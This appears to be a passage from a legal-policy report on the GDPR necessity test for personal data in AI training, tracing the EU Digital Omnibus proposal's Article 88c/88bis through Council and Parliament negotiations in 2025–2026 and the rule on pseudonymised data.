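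Testing classes of personal data one at a time has a weakness that favours developers. Suppose a regulator tests ten classes this way with a margin of 1 point, and removing each class lowers the model's score by half a point. Every class would be judged unnecessary. But if the losses add up, removing all ten lowers the score by 5 points, and the model is no longer equally effective. Ganesh and colleagues found that one person's data can often stand in for another's. The same may be true of whole categories, so that each is dispensable only as long as the others remain. The final test therefore has to remove together all the data that the developer would be told to leave out.

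In the opt-out study, Fan and colleagues suspected that removing the major publishers did little harm because many smaller ones carried the same information. They then removed the whole list of news publishers and still found no loss in performance, even on questions about current events. They attributed this to republished articles and other sources. The same may not hold for names, since a page that mentions an obscure person may have no equivalent elsewhere.

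### The pending change to the GDPR

The necessity test could soon change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a new GDPR Article 88c on personal data in AI development. As quoted by SealMetrics, a web analytics company, the article covers processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller" and excludes cases in which people's rights outweigh those interests. EAIF (2026), a statement on the proposal, lists the proposed safeguards, which include data minimisation and a right to object.

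At first, the member states explicitly rejected the article in their draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described a draft that had dropped the article and left much of the reform to explanatory passages and guidance from the European Data Protection Board. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, was due to agree its position at the end of that month. It took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by AAVIT, a Czech industry association.

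In September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, brought the article back under a new number, 88bis. The Council adopted its position on 21 October, a date given in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), its press release. According to KIberblick, the main points on AI training are:

- Developers may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without consent.
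- Safeguards and the existing right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.
- Sensitive data, such as health information, may be in the training text only incidentally. A developer who finds it must delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.
- Pseudonymised data doesn't count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. If the recipient passes it to someone who can, the GDPR applies to that transfer.

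Critics say this leaves little of the test. noyb reads Article 88bis as automatically assuming that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest, and argues that the safeguards add nothing because the rules they refer to would apply anyway. In *KI* (2026), a statement on the September draft, noyb had already warned that companies would no longer have to weigh interests case by case. ETUCE, a European federation of education unions, is more cautious. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), it acknowledges that the balancing test formally remains, but fears that a law recognising AI development as a legitimate interest will tilt the result. It also objects that the Council's draft dropped the Commission's protections on data minimisation.

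KIberblick, by contrast, writes that the balancing test stays because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a critical report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, also says Article 6 remains the legal basis, but calls it shaky.

If that is right, the necessity test should survive too, since Article 6(1)(f) allows only processing that is "necessary" for the interest. The general duty of data minimisation in Article 5 and the right to object would also continue to apply. A presumption in favour of AI companies would make the first condition for legitimate interest easy to meet and could weaken the third, but it would have much less effect on the second, necessity. However important a company's interest, regulators could still ask whether it would have got an equally good model from pseudonymised text. In practice, though, they may stop asking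 this if they believe that the legislature has already approved AI training.

The rule on pseudonymised data could matter more than Article 88bis. If a publisher replaced every name in its archive and sold the result to a developer who couldn't identify anyone, the developer wouldn't be processing personal data, so it wouldn't have to show that the processing was necessary. That would give developers a strong reason to find out how good a model they can train on such text. But developers would avoid the necessity test only if they really couldn't recognise people from the rest of the story. The Council wants the European Data Protection Board to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation must involve in practice.

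Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package, and that Germany wanted, among other things, an advance assessment of the effects of the changes to cookie rules. Nevertheless, noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI article. Germany may have supported that article but opposed the package for other reasons. In September noyb had published German proposals that, in its view, would have weakened people's rights against AI companies even further.

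The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its own position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes a joint draft that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published in June. The draft largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to gdpr-omnibus.eu's *Data Privacy Ranking*, which scores them on privacy. On 6 October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far from agreement.

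Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, and any part of Article 88bis could change before a vote. Until a new law takes effect, developers have to meet the current test.
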